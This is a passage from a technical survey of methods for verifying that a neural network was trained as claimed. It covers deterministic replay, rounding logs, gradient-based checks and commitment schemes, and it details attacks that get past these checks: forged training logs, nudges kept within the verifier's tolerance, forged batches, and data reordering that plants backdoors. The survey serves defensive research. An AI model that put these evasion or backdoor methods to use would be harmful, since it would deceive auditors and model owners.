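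Requiring a bit-exact match also means the verifier needs the same type of hardware as the trainer. Nvidia's H100, AMD's MI300X and Intel's Gaudi 3 add numbers in different patterns and treat rounding and very small numbers differently. A trainer guarding against an intruder in its own pipeline can replay segments on spare machines of the same type, but an outside verifier may not have any.

### Chips that compute wrong answers

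Even deterministic software gives different results if a chip makes a mistake. Some faulty processors occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues used two studies from 2021 to estimate a rate of about one event per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, the 30.84 million GPU-hours that Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model would include about 300 to 3,000 such events. Applying the rate to GPUs is a rough guess, because the two studies looked at ordinary processors in Facebook's and Google's data centres.

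Google gave a lower figure from experience. In its 2023 technical report on the Gemini models, it said it expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two. Its engineers found the faulty hardware with deterministic replay, in which they repeated a computation that should always give the same result and took a mismatch as a sign of a bad chip. Google was looking for broken machines and not for attackers, so a trainer may want replay whether or not anyone is trying to tamper with the run.

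The rate of corrupted steps matters a great deal to a verifier who rejects any mismatch. Suppose an 80-day run has 1,000 segments. At Google's rate, about 1% of the segments would contain a corrupted step. If 300 corrupted steps were scattered at random, about a quarter of the segments would contain one, and with 3,000, nearly all would. A strict verifier would then reject most honest runs unless the trainer had already found and repaired the errors.

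Replaying the disputed segment on a third machine can show which result was wrong, but not whether a fault or an attack caused the error, because an attacker could disguise a deliberate change as a hardware error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest looking for patterns, since natural errors should look random or match known causes such as overheating and failing memory. They list a reliable way to tell faults from attacks as an open problem, and this would first require better data on how current chips fail.

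### Recording which way each number was rounded

Srivastava and colleagues wanted a trainer and a verifier with different GPUs to reach identical weights, so that a client could hire a verifier who doesn't own the trainer's type of hardware. Their method does the arithmetic in 64-bit precision and rounds to 32 bits after each layer's computation. Differences between the GPUs' results first appear in the last digits of the 64-bit numbers, and the rounding usually removes them.

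Rounding does not make the two results match when they fall on either side of a rounding boundary. With whole numbers in place of the 32-bit grid, for example, the trainer might get 2.499 and round to 2, while the verifier gets 2.501 and rounds to 3. To prevent this, the trainer records that it rounded down, and the verifier then rounds down to 2 as well.

The verifier must not copy every rounding decision, though. Suppose the trainer gets 3.001 and rounds down to 3, while the verifier gets 2.999. The verifier would round to 3 on its own, but an instruction to round down would send it to 2. The trainer therefore records a direction only when its result is far enough from the nearest grid point, and otherwise writes a mark that tells the verifier to ignore the entry. The method works as long as the two GPUs never differ by more than a certain amount on any single layer. The researchers found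 suitable thresholds by measurement, so an operation or GPU they did not test might need a new one.

Once honest runs match exactly, the trainer can log a hash of each checkpoint and does not need to store the weights for comparison. The trainer puts the hashes in a Merkle tree and gives the root to the verifier, whom the paper calls an auditor. The verifier repeats the whole training using the rounding log, builds its own tree and compares the roots.

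If the roots differ, the two sides search for the point where their runs diverged. They compare the hashes of the two halves of the tree, move into the half that contains the first difference, and repeat until they reach a matching checkpoint followed directly by one that doesn't match. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds. A judge then has to redo only the steps between those two checkpoints, which takes little hardware. A trainer who refuses to reveal a hash within the time limit loses. Teutsch and Reitwießner designed this procedure for blockchains, where checking a long computation done by someone else poses a similar problem.

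Srivastava and colleagues trained ResNet-50, with 23 million weights, from scratch for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned the 117-million-weight GPT-2 on Shakespeare for one epoch. They used three Nvidia GPUs, the A40, the Titan Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti, and every pairing of trainer and verifier produced identical weights. When they rounded without the log, the models diverged.

The trainer took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as ordinary training, and the verifier took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Together, they cost about 2.5 to 3 times as much as an unverified run. This is comparable to the cost of a parallel build, with the advantage that the two builders can use different hardware.

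The rounding log is also large. For GPT-2 it took 18 to 20 megabytes per step after compression, which the paper compares with 2.78 gigabytes for a proof-of-learning checkpoint. The reported saving of more than 140 times assumes that the trainer would otherwise save a checkpoint at every step. If the trainer saved one every 150 steps, the two logs would be about the same size. For ResNet-50 the rounding log took about 91 megabytes per step, roughly as much as the model's 32-bit weights, so the whole run of 78,000 steps would need about 7 terabytes.

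The verifier had to correct only 20 to 25 roundings per step, out of hundreds of millions of logged values. With coarser rounding, to 27 bits or fewer, it needed no corrections in these tests. The loss of precision barely affected the models, though training took longer. If someone could predict which values would need correcting, the log could be much smaller.

A dishonest trainer might try to steer the result by logging whichever rounding suits it in cases where the verifier will follow the log. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would let the trainer choose only from a small set of models, all of which follow the agreed data and settings. I would put more weight on how little each choice changes than on how few choices there are. At 25 corrections per step, the ResNet-50 run would offer almost 2 million choices, each of which moves a single number by the smallest possible amount.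 They leave a full analysis and training on more than one machine to later work.

### Calibrating how much honest replays differ

The third remedy is to let the hardware differ, measure how much honest replays vary, and have the verifier reject anything outside that range. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to fine-tuning that a model's owner has outsourced. The trainer saves its state at the end of each segment and commits to these states with a Merkle root. A committee of verifiers then replays segments chosen by public randomness that becomes available only after the commitment.

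The committee does not compare the weights directly. At the end of a replayed segment, it takes the logged weights and its own, computes the gradient at each on the same batch, and compares the two gradients number by number. Su and colleagues prefer gradients because steps such as *clipping*, which caps the size of an update, can shrink the traces of tampering before they reach the weights. If ΔW is the difference between the two sets of weights, the difference between the gradients is

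g(W + ΔW) − g(W) = H · ΔW,

where H is the average curvature of the error between the two points, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. A small shift in the weights therefore counts for more in directions where the model's error responds strongly.

The verifier also sorts the gradient differences by size and reads off 23 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, because a single distance can hide a few large differences among millions of tiny ones. It does this for both the absolute differences and the differences relative to the size of the gradient.

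To set the limits, someone runs a short stretch of honest training and replays it on several types of GPU. For each weight they record the largest difference in the gradient, then take the same percentiles of these differences and multiply them by a safety factor of 3. A segment passes only if all its percentiles are within these limits. Su and colleagues calibrated on ten GPUs, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD, with a language model (Qwen3-4B), a text classifier (BERT-large), an image classifier (ResNet-152) and an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5).

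#### How often it rejects honest work

Without the safety factor, limits calibrated on the first 100 steps rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 honest steps. These limits are fairly lenient because differences are larger early in training. With the safety factor, limits calibrated on one GPU caused no false rejections on the other two GPUs tested, but limits calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 1.1% of honest segments when applied to general instructions.

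Even a 1.1% false rejection rate per segment would be a problem for a verifier who checks many segments and rejects the run if any one fails. With 25 segments, an honest trainer would have about a 24% chance of rejection if the failures were independent. The paper's calculation of the trainer's deposit assumes a rate of 0.5% for the whole task, so the owner would need to recalibrate for each new dataset.

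#### What it catches

Su and colleagues first tried four crude ways of cheating: skipping a tenth of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing in lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. They tampered with 200 of 1,000 segments, and the check caught all 200 and rejected no honest ones. With one-step segments, the gradient differences were about 700 times the limits in the closest case and over 2 million times in the clearest.

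A more careful attacker knows the limits and stays within them. In the paper's version of this attack, the trainer adds a second gradient to each update to push the model towards a wrong answer on a chosen example. This gradient is as strong as the check allows. The researchers tested the attack on 100 examples that the model only narrowly got right, which are the easiest to flip. With no check, it flipped 86% of them on Qwen3-4B and all of them on ResNet-152 and BERT-large. Under OVIG's limits, it flipped none.

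The attack would hardly have shown up in tests of overall accuracy. In a separate experiment, the attacker flipped all ten of its chosen predictions on ResNet-152, and the model's accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

They ran the same attack against a check in the style of proof-of-learning. This check measures the Euclidean distance between the weights and accepts any distance up to the largest honest one seen in calibration. The table gives the share of chosen predictions that the attacker could still flip.

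| Model | 1 step per segment | 10 steps | 100 steps | 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| ResNet-152 | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OVIG's figure was 0% in every case. The weight-distance check is weaker on longer segments because its tolerance has to grow with segment length. The researchers built both the attack and the defence and compared checking rules rather than complete systems, so the two might rank differently under other attacks.

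The attack ran for only 100 steps, so it is unclear whether small pushes could add up over a longer run. On Qwen3-4B, the typical push covered about 0.0014% of the gap between the right answer and the wrong one. If the pushes grew in proportion to the number of steps, a million steps would cover about 14% of the gap, which would still not change a typical prediction.

The formula for the gradient difference suggests a weakness that the tests did not cover. A change to the weights produces almost no gradient difference if the error on the comparison batch hardly curves in the direction of the change. Because the published task fixes the order of the data, the trainer can work out the comparison batch in advance and could search for such changes. Choosing the batch after the trainer has committed to its log would make this harder. This weakness does not contradict the results of Su and colleagues,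 who limit their claims to "gradient-visible deviations".

Checking only a random sample of the gradient, 200,000 of about 25 million numbers for Qwen3-4B, makes the comparison about 200 times faster. The sample closely reproduces the overall profile, but changes confined to a few numbers are harder to detect, and detecting them was one reason for using percentiles.

#### What it costs and leaves out

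The reported overhead is 14.3% over unverified training, excluding the initial calibration. This is for fine-tuning 24.9 million weights of Qwen3-4B for a million steps, with segments of 2,000 steps and a five-member committee in which each member replays 5% of the segments. The committee's replays add up to a quarter of the run, so 14.3% looks low unless a replayed step takes much less compute than an original one.

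Longer segments need less storage. Saving the state at every step would take 90.6 tebibytes, while saving it every 2,000 steps takes 46.5 gibibytes. These figures are for plain gradient descent, which keeps no optimizer state, and Adam's two running averages would roughly triple them. By the paper's accounting, the rounding log of Srivastava and colleagues would need over 1,100 times as much storage for the same job, because it has to cover the whole model's computations even when only a small part of the model is being trained.

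OVIG discourages cheating by requiring a deposit that the trainer loses if a checked segment fails. This assumes that the trainer cares about money and that most of the committee is honest. An intruder in the pipeline has no deposit to lose, so only the chance of detection would deter them. The scheme also gives the verifiers access to the training data without protecting its privacy.

Su and colleagues exclude attacks on the optimizer state from their scope, and this may matter more than their other exclusions. With Adam, each replay starts from the logged weights and the logged running averages. If someone has altered those averages, the verifier's replay will use the altered values and can match the log. The protocol requires the averages at the end of a segment to be consistent with the replay, but they do not test how well that requirement holds up against an attacker.

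## How training logs have been forged

Verifiers tolerate some reproduction error so that honest logs pass, and a forger can exploit this tolerance. Suppose a thief holds the final weights of a stolen model, W_T, and the verifier accepts reproduction errors up to 5% of d_ref. The thief draws random starting weights, W_0, which lie roughly d_ref away from W_T, divides the straight line between them into twenty equal jumps, and logs the points as checkpoints of a training run that never happened. If replaying training from each checkpoint barely moves the weights, the result is close enough to the next logged checkpoint to pass.

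If a replay moves the weights by a distance m and the jump to the next checkpoint has length s, then

d(W′_{t+k}, W_{t+k}) ≤ m + s,

and the segment passes whenever m + s ≤ δ. A careful thief would make 25 jumps of 4% and leave 1% for the movement of the replay.

Tightening the tolerance only increases the number of jumps the thief needs. At 1% of d_ref the thief needs a hundred, and a run of 78,000 steps with a checkpoint every ten steps has 7,800 segments to spread them over. To rule out the line by distance alone, the verifier would need a tolerance δ so small that all the segments together could not cover d_ref. Honest replays are too noisy to meet that tolerance. Jia and colleagues measured an error of about 0.1% of d_ref for a single step, and 78,000 single-step segments with a tolerance that large would allow a total drift of 78 times d_ref.

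An intruder in the training pipeline can also exploit the tolerance δ by letting the real training run and nudging the weights by less than δ in each segment. Later training may undo some of the nudges, but each one passes the verifier's check. Su and colleagues' steering attack worked this way and got past a weight-distance check.

### Altering the data until the replay agrees

*"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented the first attack that worked, in the same year the protocol was published. An adversarial example is an image with small, deliberate changes that make a classifier mislabel it. The attack uses the same technique to make images that push a training step where the forger wants it to go. This stays within the original threat model, which lets the forger alter the training dataset.

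Their simplest version trains a fresh model honestly for a while, then alters the last batch so that a single step reaches the stolen weights. This failed on CIFAR-10, where the forged log's largest error was 28% of d_ref, compared with 3.3% for an honest log. Fang and colleagues could not make it work either. They attribute the failure to a CIFAR-10 image having only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000 to match. That comparison isn't decisive, because a batch of 128 images has about 393,000 numbers. The argument is much more convincing for ResNet-50, which has 23 million weights.

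The version that works only needs each step to do almost nothing. The forger

1. draws random numbers from the declared starting distribution, puts the largest where the largest stolen weight sits, the second largest where the second largest sits, and so on;
2. places checkpoints at equal distances between this start and the stolen weights, each within δ of the last;
3. takes a batch of real images for each step and alters the pixels until the gradient is close to zero, while keeping the alteration small;
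4. hashes the altered images and logs them as the training data.

The sorted start passes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test because the test ignores where in a layer each number sits. It is also closer to the stolen weights than an ordinary random start. In the third step, the forger alters images until the current model classifies them almost perfectly, so training on them barely changes the model. On CIFAR-10, about ten rounds of alteration cut the squared size of the gradient from 61 to 0.12, and the altered images looked the same as the originals.

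Zhang and colleagues count 31 gradient computations for each forged step, against one for an honest step. A forger can still do less work than honest training by logging a much shorter run, of fewer than 78,000 / 31 ≈ 2,516 steps. A faster version alters all the batches of a segment together, which works because the weights hardly change within a segment. The researchers timed both versions on the two ResNets from the original paper and on a ResNet-18 trained on ten classes of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. The table gives the lengths of forged logs that passed and took less time than honest training.

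| Dataset | Honest run | Altering one batch at a time | Altering a whole segment together |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78,000 steps | 1,000 to 4,000 steps | 1,000 to 6,000 steps |
| CIFAR-100 | 78,000 steps | 1,300 to 1,700 steps | 1,500 to 4,000 steps |
| Ten ImageNet classes | 20,200 steps | 500 to 3,000 steps | 500 to 18,000 steps |

Shorter forged logs have jumps too long to pass verification, and longer ones take more compute to forge than training does. The checkpoint interval was k = 100 throughout, so a forged log of 1,000 steps has only ten segments. If each jump stays within the honest error of 3.3%, ten jumps cover at most a third of d_ref, which suggests how much the sorted start helps.

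Researchers disagree about how much computation the forgery takes. Fang and colleagues timed the released code and found that each round of alteration took as long as about 14 gradient computations, whereas Zhang and colleagues had counted three. At that rate, a forger who altered one batch at a time and wanted to use less computation than training could complete only about 540 steps on CIFAR-10, too few to pass verification. The whole-segment version would still take less computation than training.

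Several additional checks would not have caught these logs. The attack passed with Q = 1 and with Q = 3. Because Q = 3 covers every full segment in a 390-step epoch, the attack does not depend on the verifier replaying only the largest updates. The forger could make the intermediate models' accuracy rise as it does in honest training. The attack also worked when the forger and the honest trainer used separate halves of CIFAR-10, so a verifier could not detect it by looking for altered copies of the owner's images. Tightening the tolerance as training converges would help a little, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the forger can respond by spacing the later checkpoints more closely.

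### The original authors reply, then break the protocol themselves

In the 2022 reply cited in the previous sections, some of the protocol's designers objected mainly that Zhang and colleagues had let the forger choose the checkpoint interval, k. With k = 100 on CIFAR-100, replay errors are so large that the attack could use a tolerance of 10% of d_ref. When Fang and colleagues reduced k to 10, which also lowers the tolerance, the attack failed on that dataset. They attribute the failure to small constants that software adds when computing the error, to avoid dividing by zero. Because of these constants, even a perfect prediction leaves a small gradient, which no alteration of the images can remove.

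They also noticed that the honest replay errors in the attack paper were about ten times smaller than their own, and inferred that Zhang and colleagues had created and verified the logs on the same machine. This matters less than they suggest, because Zhang and colleagues required the forged log's error to be lower than the honest error. A larger honest error on a second machine would have made that requirement easier to meet.

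Fang and colleagues proposed keeping the training data from the forger by publishing only hashes. They expected that without real images to start from, the forger's search for suitable data would not converge. This is reasonable against an attack that works by altering data. But the weights also barely move whenever the product of learning rate and gradient is tiny, and the protocol lets the trainer declare the learning rate, so a forger can simply choose a tiny one. "Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think", a follow-up by some of the same researchers, argues that the problem is worse than the earlier attack showed.

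Their *infinitesimal update attack* requires the stolen weights W_T, the architecture and the value of δ. The forger interpolates checkpoints between a random start and W_T, declares a learning rate so small that no gradient could move the weights by more than δ/k in one step, and fills in the rest of the log, including the training data, with random values. When the verifier replays a segment, the weights barely move, so the result is within the tolerance of the next checkpoint.

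Fang and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20 and ResNet-50 with the original training setup and a tolerance of 0.8% of d_ref. They assumed the strongest possible verifier, one that replays every update in the log. The forged logs passed with errors far below the tolerance. Forging takes about one arithmetic operation per weight per checkpoint, so the whole log for ResNet-20 with k = 10 takes about 2 billion operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. Reducing k doesn't stop the attack, because the forger then has more segments over which to spread the distance.

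Chang and colleagues describe the same trick in terms of noise. The protocol treats each logged update as a computed step plus some hardware noise. The forger makes the computed step almost zero and passes off the whole change from random weights to a finished model as noise.

A tolerance that depends on the size of the update closes this hole. If g is the logged update and g′ the replayed one, the verifier accepts only if

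‖g − g′‖ < α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖).

When the replay hardly changes the weights, the right-hand side is almost zero and the forged segment fails. With α = 1, the rule also requires the two updates to point within 60 degrees of each other. Fang and colleagues found that the rule rejected both their own attack and the one by Zhang and colleagues. A model honestly trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs. They don't claim the rule is the best possible, and they leave open whether a forger could get around it.

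Setting α = 1 would let an intruder add a hidden change in any direction that is nearly as large as the genuine update. A trainer guarding its own pipeline would want α as close to the relative error of an honest run as the hardware allows, and an absolute limit as well.

### Choosing what the verifier will check

The 2021 paper acknowledged that a forger who knows Q can hide false updates by including Q genuine updates that are larger. Fang and colleagues turned this into a working attack, the *blindfold top-Q attack*. The forger places one checkpoint per epoch on the line from a random start to W_T. At the beginning of each epoch, the forger trains honestly for k·Q steps with a very large learning rate, then interpolates from the resulting weights to the next epoch's checkpoint.

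The interpolated updates must be smaller than the genuine ones, which is easy to arrange. With k = 10, an epoch has 39 segments. If Q = 5, the genuine updates move the weights away by at most five large jumps, and the forger has 34 smaller updates to bring them back. In the tests, which also used Q = 5, the verifier replayed only genuine updates and accepted every log. At k = 10, the forger trains honestly for 50 of every 390 steps and so does about 13% of the work of the real run.

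The random checks that the 2021 paper suggested would soon catch the blindfold attack. The declared settings do not produce its interpolated updates, so those updates are invalid even by the old tolerance. The infinitesimal attack needs a different repair because every segment passes, whichever ones are checked.

### What a proof of security would require

Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently prove proof-of-learning secure, because a proof would depend on unsolved problems in the theory of deep learning. The verifier would need the tightest tolerance that still accepts honest work. Fang and colleagues prove that such a tolerance exists for any chosen acceptance rate, but computing it would take a model of hardware noise that nobody has. A verifier who replays only part of the log would also need a *representative subset*, a selection of segments whose validity guarantees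 that all the others are valid. Nobody knows how to find one, and the size of an update is not a good way to choose segments.

The hardest gap concerns logs that contain no false step at all. Someone who knows W_T might find a genuine training path to it with less computation than the owner spent. The researchers tried several ways of doing this on the ResNets, and all of them failed:

- Training again with the same recipe but different randomness led elsewhere. ResNet-20 models ended 71.5 apart on average, which is more than the length of the weight vector itself (55.5).
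- Reordering the data could not steer a model towards the stolen one. They computed the update from every single training image, both at a fresh start and after 200 epochs of training, and every one led away from W_T. A batch averages such updates, so a small step on any batch would also lead away.
- Synthetic data did not help, because changes that brought the model closer to W_T tended to make it worse at its task, and the reverse.
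- An optimizer rigged to combine past updates in the direction of W_T did get steadily closer, but was still far away after as much computation as honest training takes.

These tests suggest that a genuine training path requiring little compute is unlikely for networks of this kind. The researchers acknowledge that the tests provide little evidence about methods nobody has tried.

How much these forgeries matter depends on who chooses the inputs. The original protocol lets the trainer declare the starting weights, data order and settings after the fact, so a thief can search all possible runs for one that ends at W_T. If the data, their order, the settings and the seed for the starting weights are all fixed before training, and training is bit-exact, only one final model is possible. It then no longer matters whether some path to W_T takes little compute, which is an open question. The thief's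 one possible run will almost certainly end somewhere other than W_T, as the independent ResNets did.

This only works if the thief cannot choose the seed after stealing the model. Otherwise the thief could privately search for inputs that suit the forgery, commit to them, and then pretend to start training. To prevent this, someone else must supply the randomness, or the inputs must be dated before the model existed.

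Even if training isn't bit-exact, fixing the inputs means that forgery takes a lot of compute. With an ordinary learning rate and a sensible δ, a replay moves the weights by more than δ, so the thief has to do the training to know where the next checkpoint must go. The thief can still steer the weights by up to δ per segment, as an intruder can, so the lack of a good model of noise still matters. If the verifier chooses segments at random once the log is final, it doesn't need a representative subset, but it catches a false segment with some probability rather than with certainty.

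The training code has to be fixed and readable too. Chang and colleagues consider a trainer who submits its training algorithm as an executable program, which can contain the stolen weights and a hidden term that pulls the model towards them. If the term is strong, training reaches those weights in far fewer epochs than honest training would. Every segment replays correctly, even bit for bit, because the verifier runs the same program. The 2021 paper dismissed this attack, arguing that the verifier would see the final weights in the training objective, but that is true only if the verifier can read the code.

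The defence they propose has the verifier construct synthetic data that would produce a similar path through the logged checkpoints, rather than replay the original training data. The verifier then trains new models on the synthetic data and measures their accuracy. A forged path should yield poor data, so when two parties claim the same model, the verifier believes the one whose path yields better data. This suits a dispute over ownership better than an audit, where there is only one log and nothing to compare it with. They noted that earlier schemes based on retraining had not been repaired, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) also lists proof-of-learning that withstands adversaries as an unsolved problem.

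### The same checkpoints with different data

In all these attacks, the forger invents checkpoints for a model that somebody else trained. In *data forging*, the real trainer keeps the genuine checkpoints but changes the data that supposedly produced them, so that it can deny using some of the examples it trained on.

One method of forging logs came from work on *machine unlearning*, the removal of a person's data from a trained model, which privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation may require. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, pointed out that a training step uses only the average gradient of a batch, and that many batches have nearly the same average. A trainer can therefore replace every batch in its log that contains the unwanted example with one that doesn't but gives almost the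 same update. The log then describes a run without the example, though the model hasn't changed. To find each replacement, Thudi and colleagues draw many batches at random from the remaining data and keep the one whose gradient is closest.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) uses forged logs to dispute *membership inference attacks*, which use a model to infer that a particular example was in its training data. The trainer presents a forged log as evidence that it could have obtained the same model without the example. Reusing forged batches across many examples made the search for them about a thousand times faster. The resulting logs met the paper's standard for at least 98.8% of the examples in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 87.8% of those in CIFAR-10. The method fails for unusual examples, which have no close substitutes.

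Whether a verifier would accept these logs depends on the tolerance, δ. Jia and colleagues' rule of thumb sets δ to the size of a few gradient updates. Two updates differ by at most the sum of their sizes, so under this rule almost any batch could replace any other, and the trainer would hardly need to search for one that works.

#### Forged batches against rounding errors

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested what happens when the verifier tolerates no more error than honest replays produce. They trained four small models, with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text. They replayed each step ten times, recorded the largest Euclidean distance from the logged weights, and ran the published forging attacks on the same logs. The table compares the replay and forging errors when the forger has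 to replace every example in a batch. *Mixed precision* training does part of its arithmetic in a 16-bit format, either float16 or the less precise bfloat16.

| Arithmetic | Largest honest error, by model | Error of a fully forged batch |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶ | at least 10,000 times larger |
| Mixed precision, float16 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ | at least 10,000 times larger |
| Mixed precision, bfloat16 | 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁴ | about 100 times larger |

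A verifier with a calibrated tolerance would reject all of these. Replacing a single example is much easier, because the rest of the batch stays the same and dominates the average. With bfloat16 arithmetic and one example in 100 replaced, the forged error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. With 32-bit arithmetic and one example in 2,000 replaced, it ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest error.

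The difference depends mostly on how well the model already handles the example. An example that the model gets right contributes a tiny gradient, so the forger can swap it for another with a tiny gradient. Early in training, most examples have large gradients and no good substitute. The forger has to find a good match in every epoch, and a single bad match early in a 200-epoch run would expose the log if the verifier replays that step. Suliman and colleagues point out that the verifier therefore has to replay every step to prove that a model never saw a given example.

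Suliman and colleagues accept that choosing the tolerance is the weak point of their defence. A verifier who calibrates on an Nvidia RTX 4090 finds errors of around 10⁻⁸ for their digit classifier. An honest trainer who used a Tesla V100 would produce errors of about 10⁻⁷, or 10⁻⁶ with deterministic settings, and would fail the check. If the verifier raises the tolerance to allow for other hardware, some forged single examples pass too. Suliman and colleagues discuss the position of Baluta and colleagues, who would avoid this problem by accepting no error, on the grounds that replay with the original seeds, software and hardware is exact. Suliman and colleagues consider this unrealistic in general, since the original hardware may not be available.

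#### Batches with exactly the same gradient

Zero tolerance would still fail if a different batch could give exactly the same gradient. Suliman and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for a single example in a fully connected network, where every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. For larger batches it can. If each example has d numbers, the batch has b examples and the first hidden layer has d₁ units, there are infinitely many altered batches with the same gradient whenever

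d·b > d₁(d + b).

This requires a batch larger than the first hidden layer. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, and a hidden layer of 100 units, the batch needs at least 115 examples.

Pixels in the altered batches can take any value, while real images allow only 256 levels, so a verifier can easily reject a batch with impossible pixels. The researchers conjecture that finding an altered batch of valid images is computationally infeasible, even for simple models. Text is made of discrete units too, so the same obstacle probably protects language models, although the proofs do not cover them. The researchers also assume that the substitute batch is the same size as the original. *zkUnlearner* (2025) defines forgery more broadly and allows a smaller or larger batch, which gives the forger more batches to search.

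#### Why an intruder would use real data instead

Data forging helps a trainer hide where its data came from, but it is of little use to an attacker like the one behind Sunburst. If a clean batch reproduces an update exactly, clean training could have produced that update, so the attacker gained nothing by using a poisoned batch.

The attacker might still gain something by choosing which clean batch comes next. Shumailov and colleagues found that the order of the data alone can slow or stop learning, or teach a model behaviour that the dataset does not contain, and Thudi and colleagues built on this finding. A log of such a run would pass any replay with zero error, because every batch is real and every step is correct. The verifier could detect the attack only by noticing that the order was not the one the trainer intended.

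Both kinds of manipulation depend on knowing the current weights when choosing a batch. A forger has to compute the gradient at a checkpoint before looking for another batch that produces a matching gradient, and an attacker who reorders data picks the next batch by its effect on the current model. If the order of the batches were fixed before the first step, both would have to choose batches before those weights existed.

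## Fixing the data, order and seed before training

In most of the forgeries so far, the forger picks a learning rate, a substitute batch or a set of starting weights after learning what it has to match. A trainer who must commit to the data, settings and seed before the first step can't do this. The trainer also can't choose which batch comes next, which matters more than one might expect.

### Planting a backdoor with clean data

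Take a model with a single weight w, which starts at 0, and a learning rate of ½. Batch A pulls w towards 0 (its gradient is w) and batch B pulls it towards 1 (its gradient is w − 1). Training on A and then B leaves w at 0.5, while B and then A leaves it at 0.25. The order matters because each step computes its gradient at weights that earlier steps have already moved. Over a short run with a small learning rate η, the weights end near

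w₀ − η Σⱼ gⱼ + η² Σⱼ Σ_{k<j} Hⱼ gₖ,

where gⱼ is the gradient of the j-th batch at the starting weights and Hⱼ is the curvature there. The first sum is the same in any order. The double sum pairs each batch only with the batches before it, so it changes with the order. In the example it adds nothing for A then B and −0.25 for B then A.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, measured how much damage an attacker can do by reordering the training data. The attacker controls part of the data pipeline, such as the storage system, and trains a small model on the same batches to estimate which examples have a high loss under the real model. Reordering whole batches cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 90.5% to about 79%. Moving individual images between batches reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing. A language task was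 more robust, and reordering whole batches there made almost no difference.

The attacker can also plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern in the input sets off. It computes the gradient that a batch of poisoned images would give, draws 300 batches of ordinary images, and trains the model on the batch with the closest gradient. On CIFAR-10, an attacker who could see the model's weights got 91% of the images carrying a flag-like pattern classified as it wished, compared with 99.7% for training on real poisoned images and about 11% for normal training. Accuracy on ordinary images was 78.5%, against 79.6% without the attack, so testing would hardly have revealed it. But another pattern, made of white lines, worked on only 34% of images, and an attacker without access to the weights reached 56% with the flag.

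A verifier who only replays the training will accept a run even if the developer deliberately chose the order of the batches. Shumailov and colleagues want developers to show where the randomness that selects their batches came from. If a committed seed determines the order, the verifier can recompute it and detect any deviation.

### The order of events

The commitments only help if they happen in the right order:

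1. The trainer commits to the dataset, the training code and the settings.
2. A seed that the trainer could not predict during step 1 fixes the starting weights and the order of the batches.
3. The trainer runs the training and publishes a commitment to each checkpoint as it saves it.
4. After the last of these commitments, a public source of randomness supplies the audit seed, which decides which segments the verifier will check.
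5. The trainer opens those segments by handing over their checkpoints and data, and the verifier checks them against the commitments and replays them.

Someone who fine-tunes an existing model commits to its weights in step 1 instead of drawing them in step 2. For each run, *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), for example, publishes a Merkle root for the dataset, a hash of the starting weights, a hash of a manifest describing the run, and a public seed. The seed and the training step number determine which examples each training step uses.

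The table lists what a dishonest trainer gains when two of these events change places.

| Event that comes too early | What the trainer can then do |
|---|---|
| The seed, before the commitment to the data | Work out which examples each step will use, and alter them to steer the weights |
| The training, before the commitment to the data | Replace batches that contain forbidden examples |
| The training, before the seed | Start from weights that lie close to a model it already has |
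| The audit seed, before the last checkpoint commitment | Train honestly on the chosen segments and invent the rest |
| The opening, before the audit seed | Choose which segments to show |

Su and colleagues compute the audit seed, which picks the segments to check, by hashing the commitments to the final model and the saved states together with a random value that appears later, such as the hash of a new block on a blockchain. The later value gives the trainer only one attempt at a favorable seed. A hash of the commitments alone would also be unpredictable, but the trainer could keep changing the random number mixed into one commitment and recomputing the root and seed until the verifier would miss every false segment. If half of 500 segments are false and the verifier checks 25, about one attempt in 60 million succeeds. Each attempt takes only a few hashes, so an ordinary computer would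 need only minutes to succeed.

A similar problem arises when the verifier checks during training. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) have the trainer commit to each epoch's checkpoints with one Merkle root. The verifier then draws segments from that epoch, and the trainer deletes the others, which cuts checkpoint storage by a factor of 5 to 17. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that the check is weaker if the total number of draws is fixed and the draws are revealed one epoch at a time. A trainer who counts the draws knows when none are left, and can fabricate everything after that. The verifier could avoid this by giving every segment the same chance of a check, regardless of earlier draws.

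Committing to the settings first also conflicts with how people train models, since they often don't know the right settings until they have tried some. Nguyen and colleagues let the trainer experiment freely and commit only when it wants a run verified. Each commitment goes on a public ledger, which also keeps the failed attempts. If a trainer committed to many slightly different datasets, got a different seed for each, and presented only the run it liked best, the abandoned commitments would remain visible.

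### Deriving the seed from the data

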